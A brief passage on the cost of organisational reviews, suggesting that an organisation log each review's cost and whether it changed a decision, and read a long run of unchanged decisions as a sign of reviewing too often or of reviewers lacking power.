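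Reviews take skilled people away from other work, even when they change nothing. An organisation could record what each review cost and whether it changed a decision. If ten reviews in a row have changed nothing, the organisation may be holding them too often, or the people running them may not have the power to change anything.
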